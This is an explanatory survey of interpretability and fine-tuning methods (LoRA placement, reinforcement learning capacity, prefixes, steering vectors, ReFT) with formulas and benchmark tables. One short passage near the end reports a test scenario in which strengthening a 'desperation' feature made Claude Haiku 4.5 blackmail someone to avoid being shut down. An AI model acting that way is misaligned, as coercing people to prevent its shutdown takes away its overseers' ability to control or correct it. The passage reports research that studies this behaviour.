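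Features, however, have a problem related to polysemanticity, since one concept can be split among several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. The transcoder had split "say 'during'" into narrower features, and larger transcoders split concepts further. Ameisen and colleagues group such features by hand, which is laborious and probably loses information. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, add that even perfect features would have to pass information through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so large weights can connect two features that never interact in practice.

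The evidence so far favors starting with neurons when tracing one behavior through the MLPs of an open model, because neurons need no additional training and leave no reconstruction error. It is harder to judge whether this also holds for the leading companies' own models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of Goodfire's results to transfer, but notes that outsiders can't tell whether they do if the architecture is secret.

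Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on uses such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words. In open models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons are therefore most likely to be useful as detectors when labeled examples aren't yet available.

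## Where fine-tuning changes the weights

To change a model's behavior, developers usually collect examples of the new behavior or devise a way to score answers, then train the weights further. Training every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so they often train only a small part of the model. Researchers disagree about which part is best to train.

### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates all 8.03 billion numbers in Llama-3.1-8B: the query, key, value, output, gate, up and down matrices in each layer, the embedding, the unembedding and the norm gains.

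The main requirement of full fine-tuning is memory. Training software stores a gradient for every weight and, with the usual optimizer, Adam, two running averages based on past gradients. For a model with 8 billion weights, the averages alone take 64 GB at 32 bits each, four times as much as the weights themselves at 16 bits. According to *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

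### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning replaces a matrix $W$ with $W + \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ has as many entries as $W$. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu and colleagues proposed restricting $\Delta W$ to a low rank $r$, which makes it a sum of $r$ products $b_i a_i^{\top}$ like the single one in the smallest adapter. With the columns $b_i$ collected in $B$ and the rows $a_i^{\top}$ in $A$,

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

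where $\alpha$ is a constant. $A$ has $r \times d_{\mathrm{in}}$ entries and $B$ has $d_{\mathrm{out}} \times r$, so the adapter has $r(d_{\mathrm{in}} + d_{\mathrm{out}})$ trainable numbers.

$A$ starts with random entries and $B$ with zeros. The product $BA$ is then zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W'$, the chain rule gives

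$$\nabla_B L = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_A L = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top} G$$

While $B$ is zero, so is the gradient for $A$, and the first step changes only $B$. A plain gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the full matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G A^{\top} A$$

Full fine-tuning would change the weight matrix by $-\eta G$. LoRA's first step is the same, but limited to the $r$ input directions in $A$. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Adapter Placement* that $A^{\top}A$ averages to a multiple of the identity matrix over random choices of $A$, so on average the two steps have the same direction.

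The factor $1/r$ turns the sum of $r$ terms into an average. Adam's step sizes hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so each term initially changes by about the same expected amount, and the early learning curve is nearly the same at every rank. The curves were so close that Thinking Machines Lab worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank.

For Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter of rank 1 on every matrix in the layers has the following size:

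| Matrix | $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ | $d_{\mathrm{out}}$ | Numbers in one layer | Numbers in 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 262,144 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 163,840 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 163,840 |
| Output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 262,144 |
| Gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 | 589,824 |
| Up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 | 589,824 |
| Down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 | 589,824 |
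| **Total** | | | **81,920** | **2,621,440** |

A rank-1 adapter has about 2.6 million numbers, which Thinking Machines Lab rounds to 3 million, or 0.03% of the model. A rank-64 adapter has 64 times as many, 167.8 million. One server can keep many adapters of this size in memory at once.

LoRA saves some computation too. For an $N \times N$ matrix, full fine-tuning takes about $3N^2$ multiplications per token: $N^2$ for the output, $N^2$ to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and $N^2$ for the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA skips the last of these and adds $6Nr$ for $A$ and $B$. With $N = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, it takes 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

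### Attention or MLP

Hu and colleagues tested only attention matrices. They added 18 million trainable parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, enough for rank 8 on one type of matrix or rank 4 on two. Adapting the query and value matrices scored 73.7% on WikiSQL, a test of writing database queries, against 71.4% for query and key. Query and value became a common default, although adapting all four attention matrices at a lower rank did equally well on WikiSQL and slightly better on a second test (91.7% against 91.3%).

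In *QLORA* (2023), Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues trained adapters on top of models stored in 4 bits. According to Raschka, in their test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama they had to adapt all the matrices in the layers to match full fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines Lab ran the most careful comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on Tulu3, a dataset for following instructions, and OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. It searched for the best learning rate separately for each condition. LoRA's best rate was consistently about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a test with one shared rate can put either method at a disadvantage. The lab measured log loss, which is less noisy than scores on sampled answers.

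Adapters on the MLPs alone did as well as adapters on everything, and adapters on attention alone did clearly worse. The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only at rank 256 did worse than MLP-only at rank 128, though they had about the same number of trainable parameters (0.25 and 0.24 billion). These totals appear to include an adapter on the unembedding; counting only the adapters in the layers gives 0.22 and 0.23 billion. The order was the same in a mixture-of-experts model, where each expert had its own adapter, and in reinforcement learning on math problems.

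The explanation they suggest starts from what one training step does. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of token $i$ with respect to the trained weights, a small step on token $j$ changes the log-probability of token $i$ by

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

The dot product adds up contributions from every trained matrix, so the matrices with the most parameters usually dominate it. MLPs hold 81% of the weights in Llama's layers, so putting adapters only on attention leaves out most of the sum. When all the large matrices have adapters, the dot products stay close to those of full fine-tuning, and so does learning. If this explanation is right, MLPs are good places to train because they are large, regardless of what they store.

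Other results are less clear-cut. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) used adapters to memorize documents. MLP-only adapters did better in most settings than adapters on all modules, and attention-only adapters were consistently the weakest. In *D2-LoRA* (2026), however, adding the MLPs to an attention-only adapter raised average accuracy only from 76.4% to 77.2%, while tripling the number of parameters. Which attention matrices are adapted seems to matter little. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) compared adapting only the query and value matrices with adapting all four attention matrices, using eight pairs of adapters matched in size. Only two pairs differed significantly, both in favor of query and value, by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

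### Evidence against adapting every layer

Zhang, He and colleagues argue that one adapter can be enough. They score each matrix by the average squared gradient its adapter would receive at the start of training. In Qwen3-8B, the MLP down matrix of layer 6 accounts for 15 to 18% of the total score across 252 matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the down matrix of layer 1 scores highest. They train a rank-64 adapter on only the highest-scoring matrix. In Llama, this adapter has 1.2 million trainable parameters, compared with 167.8 million for adapters on every scored matrix.

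After training on general instructions, the Llama model with one adapter averaged 61.8 on six tests, and the model with adapters everywhere averaged 58.2. The untrained model averaged 61.0, so training with adapters everywhere made it worse. In the math and coding results, the single adapter's lead came mainly from grade-school math (86.4 against 81.5) and conversation (61.3 against 57.3), where the model with adapters everywhere again scored below the untrained model. The two adapted models scored about the same on harder math and code, where training helped.

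This is good evidence that a narrow adapter does less damage, and weaker evidence that it learns more. It doesn't contradict Thinking Machines Lab, which measured how well a model learned its training data rather than how its other abilities changed. The adapter's position still mattered. A single adapter on any one of four other matrices averaged between 55.8 and 61.0 across seven tests, compared with 63.0 for the chosen matrix. The model averaged 60.0 before fine-tuning.

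In *Where Should LoRA Go?*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) favor putting adapters only on attention. They trained two small hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with recurrent layers, on 2,000 grade-school math problems. Falcon-H1-0.5B scored 55.5% with attention-only adapters, 50.8% with MLP-only adapters and 50.4% with adapters on everything. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 39.8%, 38.3% and 37.5%, respectively.

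The test had at most 256 questions, so the gap between attention and MLPs in the Qwen model is no more than four questions. Each condition also had only one run, at a single learning rate. Using a single rate is a particular problem for comparing placements, because *A Note on LoRA* (2024), which draws on several years of commercial use, reports that small subsets of matrices needed higher rates. Adapters on attention alone or MLPs alone improved the Qwen model, but adapters on both halved its score, from 29.7% to 14.8%, which suggests that some runs went wrong.

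Borobia and colleagues' warning about recurrent layers deserves more emphasis, because many current models combine them with attention layers. Training only the recurrent layers also reduced the Qwen model's score to 14.8%, but raised Falcon's from 38.3% to 46.9%. Borobia and colleagues attribute this difference to layout, since Qwen alternates the two kinds of layer and Falcon runs them side by side. The comparison can't establish that, because the two models differ in many other ways.

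### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem, software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The basic update for one answer is

$$\text{update} = \mathrm{Adv} \times \nabla_w \log p(\text{answer})$$

where the advantage, $\mathrm{Adv}$, is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that problem. The model wrote the answer itself, so the gradient contains no new information about what is correct. Only the advantage does. If the model gets a problem right with probability $q$, one right-or-wrong reward carries at most

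$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 90% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on about 10,000 problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 answers per problem. If the reward for each answer provides one bit of information, the run could teach the model at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter has eight times that many trainable parameters, and earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter should have enough capacity. Supervised examples contain up to about 1 bit per token, so a 1,000-token answer can provide up to about 1,000 times as much information as one reward.

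The experiments fit this estimate. In reinforcement learning on two sets of math problems, rank-1 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the considerable noise of this kind of training. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work, reports that a rank-1 adapter and full fine-tuning had matching reward curves on a 3-billion-parameter model, though the runs covered only 500 training steps.

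Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They take the singular value decomposition of each frozen matrix, keep its two largest components $U \Sigma V^{\top}$, and train only the numbers $v_i$ in

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i} v_i P_i\right)V^{\top}$$

where the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Many weight matrices share the same $v_i$. With 13 such numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on grade-school math, and 120 numbers brought it to 95%. Supervised training with the same adapters reached only 83% and 84%. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, while the run could have supplied up to 90,000, so the useful part of what the model learned was tiny.

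Answer format may account for part of the improvement. In the setup Morris and colleagues used for their other experiments, the untrained model scores 88.2% on the same math test, and training 13 numbers raised the score only to 91.8%. Across six math tests in that setup, the average rose from 40.3 to 50.1, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and learned a style, such as writing longer solutions. They also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models. Thinking Machines Lab had used Llama for its smaller math runs because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves math, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

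Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, disagree that rank 1 is enough. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's answers. Averaged over six math tests, full fine-tuning scored 44.9, LoRA at rank 32 scored 42.5, and rank 1 scored 40.5, the same as the model without this further training. But LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and they used the same rate for all methods in the main comparison. The other rates they list are all lower.

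Random variation could also account for a gap of this size. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning and ran full fine-tuning with three random seeds. Across those runs, accuracy on hard math problems averaged 73.2%, with a spread of 7.6 points. In one of them, full fine-tuning scored 77.3%, compared with 78.1% for rank-8 LoRA. A two-point difference between single runs is therefore weak evidence that rank 1 has too little capacity.

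### When LoRA falls short

LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning when a dataset contains more information than the adapter can hold. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B can store about 5 million bits, roughly the content of 5 million tokens of supervised data. A rank-256 adapter can store about 1.3 billion bits. These estimates are cautious because they assume the model memorizes the data, and learning a general pattern takes less capacity. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, low-rank adapters at first learned as fast as full fine-tuning, then slowed down, and higher-rank adapters slowed down later. Rank can therefore look irrelevant on a small dataset. Dettmers and colleagues found that rank made no difference once every layer had an adapter, according to the notes on Hugging Face's *QLoRA* page.

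When trained on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and a higher rank didn't help. This is probably because training a product $BA$ works differently from training $W$ directly. Full fine-tuning also did best with small batches here, so a developer may lose little by using them.

But capacity doesn't explain the attention-only results. A rank-256 attention-only adapter, with over 200 million trainable parameters, still learned more slowly than an MLP adapter on a small dataset.

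### Training biases, norms or selected weights

Some methods train existing weights instead of adding new ones. BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that many models add to a matrix's output. The 2023 survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* reports that LoRA outperforms BitFit. Llama has no bias terms, so a developer would have to add them before using BitFit.

Llama has norm gains, about 0.3 million numbers in all. One can multiply them into the matrices that follow, so training them only rescales the columns of those matrices. This can strengthen or weaken the matrices' response to each entry, but it can't make them combine entries in new ways. Yin and colleagues got 41.8 from training only the norms, a result between those of the untrained model and rank-32 LoRA.

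They also tested IA³, which rescales keys, values and MLP activations. It scored 22.3, below the 40.5 the model scored before fine-tuning. They attribute the drop to a lack of expressive power, but a method with too little capacity should leave the score roughly unchanged. An 18-point drop looks more like the result of unstable training.

A developer can also train only some layers. *LARA* (2026) inserts small trainable modules into the residual stream. Supervised fine-tuning worked better with modules at several depths, while one module in a middle layer was enough for preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This fits the capacity argument, since a preference between two answers contains much less information than a full answer.

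Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, freeze $A$ and train only selected entries of $B$. Before training, they compute each entry's gradient on a small set of examples and select the entries with the largest average gradient or, in a second version, the largest average squared gradient. They compare these with the same number of randomly chosen entries.

With reinforcement learning on the base model Qwen2.5-7B, the results depended heavily on which entries were selected. The untrained model scored 53.6% on a set of 500 math problems. Random entries raised the score to 55.2%, and the best selected entries raised it to 76.0%, slightly above the 74.6% of a full LoRA adapter. In supervised training, random entries did almost as well as selected ones. That comparison is informative mainly for the smallest model, where random entries raised the average from 53.0 to 61.6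 and full LoRA raised it to 62.4. For the 7B model, even full LoRA gained only 0.6 points, so there was little improvement to compare.

The difference comes from how gradients add up. If a weight's gradient has average $\mu$ and independent noise of size $\sigma$ at each step, then after $T$ steps its sum is about

$$T\mu \pm \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

In supervised training, gradients at different steps pointed in similar directions (cosine 0.85 in the 7B model), so nearly any weight accumulated a useful change. In reinforcement learning, the cosine was −0.03, and most weights only drifted. Random entries recovered more of the gain in some models that had already learned to follow instructions. This may partly explain why 13 numbers were enough for Morris and colleagues, who used such models. Each of their numbers also changes whole matrices rather than a single entry.

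### Is the best place to train where the behavior is represented?

It is tempting to conclude from the MLP results that fine-tuning writes new behavior into the MLPs. The way gradients work gives a reason for doubt. For the down matrix in layer $\ell$, with neuron values $n$ at one position,

$$\nabla_{W_{\mathrm{down}}} L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_\ell}\, n^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_\ell} = \left(\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_L}$$

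if one ignores effects on later positions. The matrix in parentheses is the Jacobian that the J-lens averages, so a large gradient shows that a weight has leverage over the output through the layers after it. The weight doesn't have to hold anything related to the behavior.

In Sehanobish and Lovering's experiments, 70 to 98% of the selected entries were in layers 0 to 4, but the logit lens showed the largest changes in predicted tokens in late layers. Some of this pattern may come from the lens, which is unreliable in early layers. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) also found effects away from the trained weights. It put adapters only on the query, key and value matrices, but when the researchers intervened on each block's output, 58.4% of the measured effect on predictions passed through MLP blocks, whose weights had not changed.

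Fine-tuning can change what an attention head does without changing the weights it uses. The clearest example comes from a looped transformer, a model that runs the same layers several times. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) trained an adapter that made the model's attention heads follow a chain of statements further back in the text. When the adapter was on only in the first loop, heads in the later loops still read several lines further back. They were using their original weights, but training had changed the input they received.

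Removing parts of a trained adapter gives more direct evidence about where its effect comes from. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained adapters throughout a model's layers to teach it to reason. Removing all the attention adapters lowered the model's scores, though they stayed above the original model's, while removing all the MLP adapters lowered them much more. This shows which adapters that model relied on, but adapters placed differently might have taught the same behavior through other weights, much as editing a fact can work at layers where tracing doesn't find it.

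A placement experiment can show that changing certain weights is enough to produce a behavior, and how quickly the model learns it. A developer needs only these results to choose which weights to train, but explaining the new behavior still requires reading and changing activations in the trained model. Undoing the training is easier, because subtracting the update $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ restores the original weights exactly, no matter where in the network the behavior appeared.

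## Changing behaviour through inputs and activations

A developer can also change what a model computes without changing its original weights, by inserting extra vectors among the embeddings, adding extra keys and values in the attention layers, or editing activations partway through the network. Most of these methods train far fewer parameters than a typical adapter, and a provider can switch them on or off for each request.

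### Soft prompts and prefixes

An instruction such as "Answer politely" enters the model as a few rows of the embedding matrix. A soft prompt replaces those rows with vectors that training can set to any value. The developer puts $m$ trained vectors in front of the embeddings of the user's text,

$$[\,p_1, \dots, p_m,\; e_1, \dots, e_n\,]$$

then freezes the model and uses the gradient of the loss to adjust only the $p$'s. On Llama-3.1-8B each vector has 4,096 entries, so a soft prompt of 20 vectors has 81,920 trained numbers. The vectors usually match no token, so nobody can type them or read them as text.

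Prefix tuning skips the embeddings and trains keys and values directly in every attention layer. In Llama, one prefix position takes 2,048 numbers per layer, or 65,536 across all 32 layers. Twenty positions take 1.3 million, 16 times as many as the soft prompt. Prefix tuning can also put keys and values in the cache that a soft prompt can't, because the model computes a soft prompt's keys and values from the $p$'s using its weights.

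The effect of a prefix on one attention head is easy to write down. If $o_i$ is the head's output at position $i$ without the prefix, and $\hat{o}_i$ is the weighted average of the prefix's values, the new output is

$$o_i' = (1 - \lambda_i)\,o_i + \lambda_i\,\hat{o}_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. If a head gives "Sally" a score of 4 and every other token 0, a prefix entry that also scores 4 takes as much weight as "Sally", but "Sally" still gets about 55 times as much as any other word. Within the first layer, a prefix can dilute what a head copies from the text and add something to it, but it can't redirect the head from one word to another. In later layers it can, because the changed outputs alter the queries and keys there.

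### Building a steering vector

A steering vector $v$ enters further along. The software adds it to the residual stream during the run, at a strength $\alpha$ that the developer chooses:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector has 4,096 entries at one layer of Llama, and separate vectors at every layer have 131,072 entries in total. A vector for a single head's output has 128.

The simplest way to get $v$ is to run the model on contrasting prompts and subtract the average activations. As an invented example, suppose activations have two entries and a developer wants a vector for politeness:

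| Request | Polite wording | Rude wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | (2.0, 1.4) | (0.5, 1.0) | (1.5, 0.4) |
| Directions | (0.9, −0.8) | (−0.6, −0.4) | (1.5, −0.4) |
| **Average** | | | **(1.5, 0)** |

The second entry mostly reflects the topic, and subtracting within pairs removes the topic's effect. If the developer had used only the polite refund and the rude request for directions, the difference would be (2.6, 1.8), and adding it would also push the model toward talking about refunds.

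A vector's average effect can still hide failures on individual inputs. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that vectors built from contrasting examples shift behavior the wrong way on many inputs. They trace this to a few directions in which the model's response curves sharply. Removing those directions from a vector hardly changed it (the cosine with the original stayed above 0.974) but typically cut the curvature along it to a quarter of its original value.

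### Why a very large vector stops helping

Each block normalizes its input, which limits how much a larger $\alpha$ can do. With the politeness vector, an activation of (0.6, 0.8) and all norm gains set to 1, the next block receives:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Stream after steering | Input to the next block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| 1 | (2.1, 0.8) | (1.32, 0.50) |
| 4 | (6.6, 0.8) | (1.40, 0.17) |
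| 40 | (60.6, 0.8) | (1.41, 0.02) |

As the steering gets stronger, the first entry (politeness) can never exceed $\sqrt{2}$, while the second (topic) shrinks toward zero. Past a certain strength, more steering adds almost no politeness to the block's input and only removes the topic. In Llama, the normalized vector always has a length of about 64 before the gains are applied, so a huge steering vector replaces everything else at that position.

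It also drowns out the later layers. Their outputs have roughly their usual size, because they come from normalized inputs, and are therefore small next to $\alpha v$. After the final norm,

$$z \approx W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(v)$$

and the model predicts much the same token whatever the text. The damage to other positions is more limited, since the keys and values they get from the steered position also come from a normalized vector.

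### Constant vectors, biases and weight updates

A constant vector added to an MLP's output acts as a bias, and the same is true of an attention head. Adding $u$ to the head's output is the same as adding $u$ to its value at every position, because the attention weights sum to one:

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(v_j + u) = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j + u$$

This fails in DeepSeek-V4, where the weights over the text need not sum to one. The equivalence requires the same vector at the same strength on every token, so steering only the model's answer, or only the last token of the prompt, doesn't correspond to any bias.

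A weight update can do more than a fixed steering vector because its effect depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image models, describes the smallest LoRA adapter as a steering vector $b$ scaled by $a \cdot z$, where $z$ is the input. Suppose a developer wants longer explanations for beginners and shorter ones for experts. A fixed vector would shift the explanations for both groups in the same direction, but an adapter can learn an $a$ that makes $a \cdot z$ positive for one group and negative for the other.

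Removing a direction $d$ from an activation also depends on the input, since each activation contains a different amount of it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) shows how to build the removal into the weights. A matrix $W$ that writes to the stream becomes

$$W - d\,d^{\top}W$$

for a $d$ of length 1, after which the matrix can't write along $d$ at all.

Going the other way, from a weight update to a fixed vector, means giving up the dependence on the input. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, multiply an adapter by a strength $s$, take the derivative of a layer's activation at $s = 0$, and average it over many inputs $x$:

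$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\partial h(x, s)}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s=0}\right]$$

In the explanations example, the average is close to zero if half the users are experts, so the vector has almost no effect. Kunda and colleagues prove that the loss from averaging is small when the derivative varies little between inputs, and they train merged adapters to have this property. They report that the resulting vectors control single and combined behaviors more accurately than existing steering methods.

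### Representation fine-tuning

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) keeps the weights frozen but lets the edit depend on the activation. Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, write the edited activation as

$$y' = y + R^{\top}(Wy + b - Ry)$$

where $R$ and $W$ are trained $r \times 4{,}096$ matrices and $b$ has $r$ entries. The rows of $R$ are orthogonal and have length 1, so $Ry$ gives $r$ coordinates of the activation. ReFT replaces these coordinates with $Wy + b$ and leaves the rest of $y$ unchanged. If $W = R$, the formula reduces to adding the fixed vector $R^{\top}b$. If $W$ and $b$ are zero, it removes the chosen directions.

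| Method on Llama-3.1-8B | Calculation | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 20 × 4,096 | 81,920 |
| Prefix, 20 positions | 20 × 32 × 2,048 | 1,310,720 |
| Steering vector, one head | 128 | 128 |
| Steering vector, one layer | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Steering vectors, every layer | 32 × 4,096 | 131,072 |
| ReFT at rank 8, one layer | 8 × (4,096 + 4,096 + 1) | 65,544 |
| ReFT at rank 8, every layer | 32 × 65,544 | 2,097,408 |
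| LoRA at rank 8, every matrix in the layers | 8 × 2,621,440 | 20,971,520 |

### Where steering best imitates a weight update

In November 2025, Adila and Cooper asked which places in a layer allow steering to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning. They began with small changes to the three MLP matrices. With $g = W_{\mathrm{gate}}x$, $u = W_{\mathrm{up}}x$, neuron values $n$, and $\sigma$ for SiLU, the MLP's output changes by approximately

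$$(\delta W_{\mathrm{down}})\,n + W_{\mathrm{down}}\left[\sigma'(g) \odot u \odot (\delta W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x) + \sigma(g) \odot (\delta W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x)\right]$$

Adding $\delta x$ to the MLP's input instead gives

$$W_{\mathrm{down}}\left[\sigma'(g) \odot u \odot (W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,\delta x) + \sigma(g) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}\,\delta x)\right]$$

The second expression has no term for the change to the down matrix. To match the other terms one by one, a single $\delta x$ would have to satisfy $W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,\delta x = \delta W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}\,\delta x = \delta W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x$. In Llama-3.1-8B, these are 28,672 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Steering before the MLP is therefore a poor substitute for training it.

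Steering the MLP's output avoids both problems, because a flexible enough edit there can reproduce any change to that MLP. But full fine-tuning also changes attention and all the earlier layers, and those changes reach the end of the layer through the residual connection, bypassing the MLP. Adila and Cooper therefore recommend steering after the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream. As support, they report that the MLP supplies only about 40 to 70% of a layer's output. That figure compares the sizes of the two vectors, so it isn't a direct measure of how much of fine-tuning's effect bypasses the MLP.

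They also computed the exact difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. Adding this difference to the original's activations reproduces the fine-tuned model perfectly, but the best linear approximation to it did no better than ReFT. This suggested that good steering would need a nonlinear edit. The follow-up paper, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), mostly withdrew that suggestion. In Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, linear and nonlinear edits performed about equally well after training.

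The paper compared rank-8 edits at the end of every layer with full fine-tuning, LoRA and ReFT on six tests of reasoning, math and long inputs. The numbers below are average differences from full fine-tuning, in percentage points:

| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Steering after each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 |

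Steering came close to full fine-tuning while training about a tenth as many parameters as LoRA. According to the abstract, steering consistently outperforms LoRA, but this is true of the two smallest models and not of Qwen3-4B.

The advantage over ReFT is weaker evidence about where to edit. The November post says ReFT edits the MLP's output, whereas Adila and colleagues say it already edits the residual stream. Their method also drops ReFT's orthogonality constraint, so the gap may come from the form of the edit rather than its location. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions, the model won 11.00% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo with their linear method and 10.96% with ReFT at every layer.

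Even with one fixed vector per layer, Llama-3.1-8B stayed within 2 points of full fine-tuning on average. It matched full fine-tuning on Winogrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to (86.6% against 86.4%), but fell 4.3 points short on grade-school math. Fixed vectors probably do this well because much of what a model learns from a multiple-choice dataset, such as how to present the answer, is the same for every question.

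Steering and weight updates also differ in what they can express, even when both are linear. In a simplified layer that computes $x + WF(x)$, changing $W$ leaves the term $x$ as it was, while a linear edit $A$ at the end gives

$$(I + A)\left(x + WF(x)\right)$$

and so treats both terms alike. Only the combination can adjust them independently. In practice, adapters and steering trained together tended to learn the same directions, so Adila and colleagues forced them to be orthogonal. This helped on some tasks and not on others.

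### Which features steer behavior

A developer can also take a steering direction from a learned feature or a probe instead of contrasting prompts. But a feature that activates on a concept does not necessarily affect what the model writes about it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (*Circuits Updates*, May 2026) described two features from an Anthropic model that both activated on "What is the color of grass?" and promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

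The two features had different effects because they connect to different later features. The effective one connects to features for naming colors, including one for saying "green". The other connects to features for writing color codes, and suppressing it changed the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether such connections help predict which feature will steer. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the right feature had an average rank of 0.457 when Opus saw only the texts that activated each feature most. Adding the tokens each feature promotes barely helped (0.446). Adding its downstream connections instead improved the rank to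 0.381, and using all three kinds of information improved it to 0.355. The test was small and even the best result was far from perfect, but the near-chance score for activating texts suggests that a feature's description may be a poor guide to whether it will steer.

The same method picked out one of several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, strengthening that feature made the model commit blackmail, and strengthening the others had no effect.

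### Steering compared with prompting

The obvious alternative to editing activations is to write an instruction in the prompt. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting with edits made with lenses, sparse autoencoders and probes. These edits translated an activation into readable features, increased one feature, and translated the result back into an activation. On 210 open-ended prompts and four models of up to 8 billion parameters, the logit and tuned lenses introduced simple concepts most reliably, ahead of autoencoders, probes and ordinary steering vectors. This setup favours lenses somewhat, because a simple concept usually has a token of its own. All the interventions tended to make the text less coherent, and plain prompting did better.

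*AxBench* (2025) confirmed the gap on a larger scale, with 500 concepts. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for fluency and for relevance to the request, and the score is the harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, list its results beside those of their own method:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
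|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT at rank 1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
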